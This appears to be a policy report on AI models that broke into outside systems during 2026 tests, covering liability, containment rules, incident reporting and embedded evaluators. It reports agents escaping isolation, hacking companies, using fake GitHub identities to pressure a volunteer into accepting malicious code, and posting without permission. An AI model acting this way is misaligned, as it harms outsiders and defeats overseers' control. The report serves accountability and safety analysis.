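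In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to a news report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Irregular had run that test too. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases may share a cause because Irregular was involved in all three, so they are weak evidence about how often other evaluators' tests go wrong.

### A government test with internet access

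AISI had connected its test to the internet so that models could download tools. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

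AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It notified GitHub before publishing its account on 4 August, helped to remove what the agents had left behind, and planned an independent review by METR. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test.

### Criminal law and the tester's intent

The initial disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI mention no lawsuit, police investigation or prosecution. The week Meta confirmed its case, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked the company for a detailed timeline and asked whether it had told any federal agency (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026)). Her letter set a deadline of 7 September but did not open a formal investigation. No court seems to have decided who is responsible when a model under test breaks into a stranger's computer, so the legal position depends on laws written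 for human intruders.

Guilt under both the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act depends on what the accused intended or knew. Testers who believed a model was attacking a sealed practice network intended only access they were entitled to, so carelessness about the network's connections would not make them guilty. Both acts also cover some reckless damage, but a prosecutor must still prove that the accused intended the unauthorised access or knew that the act was unauthorised.

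Testers lose some of this protection as they learn more. Courts in both countries can treat people who deliberately avoided confirming a suspicion as if they had known. The British offence does not require the accused to have had a particular computer in mind. An evaluator who told an agent on the open internet to break into whatever it could find would therefore have little defence. AISI is in a much better position because it gave its agents a practice target and stopped the runs when it discovered the attacks.

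OpenAI's early warnings make its case harder, but they look more like evidence of poor communication than of criminal intent. A prosecutor would have to find someone who knew the models were entering other people's systems, or who chose not to find out.

Neither country's law treats software as a person, so prosecutors must look for intent among the people who ran the test, even when a model's written reasoning shows that it identified a target as real. In the case of the company that shared a name with the fictional target, the model identified the company as real and continued. A human tester who did that could face charges, and the tester's employer might have to pay for the harm.

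Existing protections for security researchers are poorly suited to accidents. The US Justice Department's policy covers deliberate good-faith testing, but nobody had chosen to test these outside systems. Anthropic also took three days to notify the systems' owners, which would have missed Belgium's 24-hour deadline.

### Who would pay the outsider

A company seeking compensation would probably do better with a negligence claim, which requires a failure to take reasonable care but no intent. The company would still have to show that the tester owed it a duty of care and that the failure caused its loss. Courts in both countries often refuse to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases, which could exclude much of the cost of investigating a break-in.

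A tester would now find it hard to argue that such an accident was unforeseeable. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes a laboratory test, run before the July disclosures, in which a company forgot to turn on an agent's safeguards and the agent broke into a system and stole credentials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that letting a model loose on the internet "has a blast radius".

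The evaluator is an obvious defendant if it left the connection open, but the developer supplied the model, agreed to reduce its safeguards and may have written its instructions. Blunt Rochester rejected Meta's explanation, calling misconfigurations by testing partners unacceptable "when the stakes are this high". Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could both have checked the connection and monitored the tests better. Responsibility was similarly unsettled between the two organisations that shared the drains at Pirbright.

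In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September, it said it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Further tests suggested that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The revised account could affect how a court divides the blame. The open connection is mainly a reason to blame the people who set up the test, but a model's recklessness is a reason to blame the company that trained it, even when an outside evaluator made the first mistake.

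The owner of the breached system might also bear some of the loss. Anthropic's models exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords, which could reduce the owner's compensation or lead its customers to complain. But poor security is not consent, and the owner had no chance to prepare for the test.

### What permission could require

Anthropic has already made containment a condition of some outside testing. In August it asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

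- Run tests without internet access by default, and verify the isolation before each evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out first, under close human supervision.
- Check that the task is solvable.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes outside those limits.

Some evidence supports checking that tasks are solvable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the Hugging Face test. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. AISI also found faulty task instructions in some runs, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

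A developer can introduce such conditions quickly by contract, but it also decides whether the tester has met them, and it may overlook risks to third parties when it wants a result before a release. Meeting the conditions also costs small evaluators money. The conditions reduce the risk but do not remove it. OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment that the company had already tested.

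An activity licence could require an independent inspector to check the test environment before testing starts, as happens at laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. It could also require the tester to report accidents and carry insurance. This would suit permanent test facilities better than a small team that needs to examine a new model within days. An auditor licence could include the same conditions, but the FRONTIER Act's grounds for revoking an auditor licence do not specifically include harm to outsiders.

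A statutory defence could protect testers from prosecution if they had met a containment standard and promptly told anyone affected, while leaving victims' right to compensation intact. Prosecutors could attach similar conditions to a non-prosecution policy or an informal tolerance arrangement, but they could not create a right to compensation.

Insurance would help compensate outsiders for losses too large for a small evaluator to pay, and it would give the insurer a reason to inspect the test environment. A developer could instead give the evaluator an indemnity, a promise to cover claims against the evaluator. This would let small evaluators keep working, but the indemnity should apply only if they follow the containment rules, so that they still have a reason to be careful. Neither insurance nor an indemnity can prevent a prosecution, and the FRONTIER Act's immunity would not cover most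 accidents of this size.

### Reporting accidents and admitting auditors

When a model enters an organisation's system, that organisation needs to know first, because it may have to change passwords or warn customers. A public report can wait a little longer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. A reporting system that used this definition would cover AISI's failed attacks as well as successful break-ins.

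Companies may fear that reporting will lead to lawsuits, a risk the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned of in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*. A representative of the Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, argued that a well-designed system would lower the risk because companies could show that they had learned from earlier accidents. Both could be right, since a report might help the first victim prove a claim, while improvements made because of it might protect the company against the next claim.

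OpenAI began developing its reporting scheme after outside researchers exposed an episode it had not disclosed. Its agents had left about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI had treated the wiki episode as a finding about model behaviour, but handled the Hugging Face episode as a security incident.

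On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, along with six reports on its models' behaviour. Under the framework, cases are either ready to disclose or go to a small or large investigation. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI将向美国政府提议设立AI安全报告机制*, a Chinese financial news report, disagreements about disclosure go to an internal safety group and then to company leaders, and OpenAI planned to propose a reporting system to the US government. Until the law requires reports, the company that caused an accident decides whether to publish one.

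OpenAI has also asked Congress to require independent assessments, incident reports and written notice when a model gets around security controls. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that the notice rule would cover the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That depends on whose controls the rule covers. OpenAI's models broke through OpenAI's own controls, whereas the Anthropic and Meta incidents began with configuration errors, as Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. A rule about unauthorised access to outside systems would cover all the break-ins, but it would cover AISI's failed attacks only if it included attempts.

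OpenAI said it would admit outside auditors to its incident investigations, according to *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian technology news report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also asks, in its principles for outside assessors, for time to fix problems before publication. Delaying publication is reasonable while a flaw remains open to attack, but an organisation whose data a model has already copied should be notified without delay.

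## Embedded evaluators and the voluntary federal framework, June to December 2026

In September 2026, after AI models under test had broken into outsiders' systems, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that a team of embedded evaluators would have ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

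Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The arrangements that followed give evaluators much more access than earlier invitations did, but still require the developer's consent.

### METR's access to Anthropic

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The six evaluators received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove sensitive information.

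The company invites them because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators can read this material and tell the public their conclusions. The public must then trust the evaluators' judgement about evidence it cannot see, so it matters a great deal who the evaluators are and what they are allowed to say.

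Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into. Evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

### OpenAI's agreements with four organisations

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has its own subject and terms.

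| Evaluator | Host | Scale | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments | No veto, but Anthropic can redact |
| METR | OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring of models | OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | As above, with an extra rule on conversations with staff |
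| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | As above, and no results on unreleased models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not a fixed report but continuing work | Monitoring and debugging training by studying models' internal workings | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results that its developer wants.)

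*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, gives the most detailed account of the terms. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, and examine some of OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents arguing that its models are safe. Transluce may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

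OpenAI had to approve the people Transluce sent. It pays for computing, equipment and desks but does not pay Transluce or its staff. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

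The agreement lets Transluce examine internal-only models but not publish the results. This is a serious restriction because outsiders often know least about a developer's newest models. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason to keep an unreleased product secret, but a company can use a model in its own research for months without releasing it, and any dangerous tendency in the model matters during that time too.

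Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, accepted an unusual restriction on what it can publish from interviews with OpenAI employees. According to Apollo's explanation, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule prevents a rumour or a misunderstanding from becoming a published finding. It also means an employee who knows about a problem cannot get it into the report merely by describing it to an evaluator.

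Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports the finding. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) therefore calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less of an outside check than a report from Apollo or Transluce would.

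### How far OpenAI fell short of its promise

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says the access it received is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

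Von Arx's point about interviews is persuasive because an evaluator with a fixed list of documents can only check for problems that somebody anticipated when writing the list. Employees can point out what is missing. If they need approval to speak to the evaluator, the company also learns who wants to talk, which would discourage anyone afraid of the consequences.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request an official statement about something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's lead on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

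There are reasonable arguments for starting small. An evaluator with a defined question and the right data may learn more in six weeks than one with staff-level access but no plan. Outsiders also create security risks. METR disclosed in *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. But Altman made the promise without these qualifications, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement did not mention the promise. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but called them a retreat from the original commitment.

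### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the first large result from this kind of access, an examination of how much AI was speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic. If AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, models could become much more capable before anyone knows how to control them.

The team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before the company announced the access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. The team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

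METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

This estimate was based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

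| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR said the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Which explanation is right matters because the acceleration looks modest at 1.4 and dramatic at 1.9.

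METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but again called this substantially uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used it extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

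METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

Anthropic's reason is serious here. Details of how a company doubled its pace of progress would help competitors do the same, and faster progress everywhere is the danger described in the assessment. But the same reason could justify removing evidence that embarrasses the company, and neither readers nor researchers who want to check METR's reasoning can tell which purpose a removal served. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so METR could not settle what it meant even with access to it.

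The public can still examine the growth in test scores and METR's uncertainty about it, but must trust METR on the rest. The government would receive the full text under the proposed FRONTIER Act, but METR's agreement with Anthropic does not guarantee that any public authority will see what the company removed from the published version.

Redaction mattered less in METR's spring 2026 pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except in cases the report identifies. An evaluator's freedom to publish evidence probably depends on how commercially valuable the subject is, even when the written terms are similar.

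### METR's review of Anthropic's own report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its models. In the public version of the August 2026 report, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

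METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public report said "less than two", which was consistent with the company's central estimate. But the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic was confident the factor was below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

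The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early warning threshold for research accelerated by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It is unclear from the filing whether METR influenced the decision. Even so, outsiders would have known much less about the disagreement if METR had been able to read only the public report.

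METR had criticized the company before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February edition and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic gave METR more access after this review, which is some evidence that it would tolerate unwelcome findings, though a finding that a model was too dangerous to use would be a harder test.

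### Personal ties, free tokens and the power to end access

Critics doubt that a friendly evaluator can be a check on a company. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the law and policy journal Just Security, Evelyn Aswad (2026) raised the general question of whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Gyges (2026) made a more hostile argument in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September, before METR had released its assessment.

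Gyges first criticised METR's social ties to AI companies. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong ties to employees of these companies, and that it worked in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosted some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to withdraw under the same standard. Gyges did not show that any member of the embedded team had such a conflict, so the comparison is a reason to check for conflicts but not to reject the findings.

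METR says accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose any that remain in the reports they affect. OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessors also has rules on disclosing conflicts and cooling-off periods. Disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give a report, but it does not make an evaluator more willing to write something that will damage a friend's company. It also works less well when readers cannot check the evidence themselves.

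The second complaint was about money. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and Gyges pointed out that these are worth a great deal. METR would need some tokens to test a company's models anyway, and it could hardly pay salaries with them. But it also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, so a company could disrupt that work by withdrawing them.

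Gyges also traced an indirect link between Anthropic and METR through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. Its main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving had funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspected that the money had been meant for METR from the start but admitted having no proof.

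METR lists many other donors, including foundations and Britain's AISI, and says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, so it could probably survive the loss of one $10 million grant. But the rule METR describes on its website covers the companies' employees, whereas Gyges was worried about their investors.

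Staffing was another objection, since METR had only about 35 employees and Anthropic had thousands. A team of that size cannot watch everything the company does, but it can still find important problems. METR reported that in March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research also found vulnerabilities. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that an evaluator's expertise and the ability to repeat its tests matter as well as access.

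Gyges considered the last objection the least important, but it is probably the hardest to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it chooses, whereas a bank cannot expel its government supervisor. METR's staff know this, which may affect what they ask for, even if it never affects what they write. Independent funding and a strict conflict-of-interest policy do not solve the problem, because neither limits Anthropic's power over METR.

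### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

The US government also relies on developers' agreement for early access to new models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreign countries and people. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

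The administration's description is accurate for the order itself, which does not require developers to obtain approval. The Commerce Department's power over exports comes from separate law. OpenAI and Anthropic had also been sharing models with the government voluntarily since 2024, under memoranda they signed with the federal AI institute.

Lawfare's description fits the choice developers now face. A company deciding whether to hand over its next model knows that the government has already removed two models from the market. It can refuse without breaking the order, but it cannot be sure of keeping its product on sale. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request, which suggests that the government may not need a formal order to get what it wants.

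This arrangement lacks the published conditions that make a licence useful to its holder. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer therefore has good reason to cooperate but no public standard to meet, and outsiders cannot judge whether officials treat companies alike. British festival organisers were in a similar position in 2023, when the Home Office enforced a requirement after years of not doing so.

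Officials who discover a dangerous capability shortly before a release may need to act within days, and some of the evidence might help an attacker. These are good reasons to allow some flexibility and to keep particular test results secret, but not to keep the framework's basic terms secret.

The framework offers outside evaluators no protection. It gives the government access to models, but gives none to METR or a university. Private testing continued alongside it, and METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still withdrawn. But a developer's consent cannot override a government order. Export controls could be a particular problem for evaluators in other countries, such as AISI, or for foreign staff at American organisations, because giving them access to a controlled model might require a licence.

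Developers may also become more cautious about testing. A company that expects an alarming result to lead to a forced withdrawal has a reason to look less closely or to insist on more control over what outsiders publish. Published rules could reduce this effect by specifying which findings would lead to restrictions and how a company could get them lifted.

### Challenges to these arrangements so far

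By early December 2026, some of the ways in which an agreement can fail had already occurred, at least in part.

| Challenge | What has happened | What is not known to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of access | OpenAI offered less access than Altman had promised | A developer expelling an embedded evaluator |
| Redaction | Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence | A developer blocking an embedded evaluator's whole report |
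| Government order | The Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models | An order directed at an outside evaluator |
| Lawsuit | Chatbot subscribers sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow AI | A suit over an embedded evaluator's agreement or findings |
| Loss of political trust | Researchers and commentators questioned the evaluators' access and independence | A government rejecting embedded evaluators because of those doubts |

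In the lawsuit, which the Associated Press reported in September, the subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow development by publicly supporting the idea. The suit was not about testing, but it could affect evaluators because Amodei had presented them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If a court found such promises unlawful, companies could still invite evaluators individually, but the evaluators would lose one of their main purposes.

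An evaluator might be sued if it published something the developer had redacted. The right to say that evidence is missing makes publishing it less tempting, but would not help an evaluator who believed the public urgently needed the evidence itself. Transluce could take such a dispute to OpenAI's oversight committee, which is part of the foundation's board and is not a public authority.

The lack of expulsions is weak evidence that access is secure, because most of these agreements are only weeks old. A developer can also end access without expelling an evaluator, by letting an agreement lapse. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI will end in January 2027. The two organisations intend to follow it with a broader assessment early that year, but they have not settled the details, and OpenAI could decline to go ahead if it dislikes the first report.
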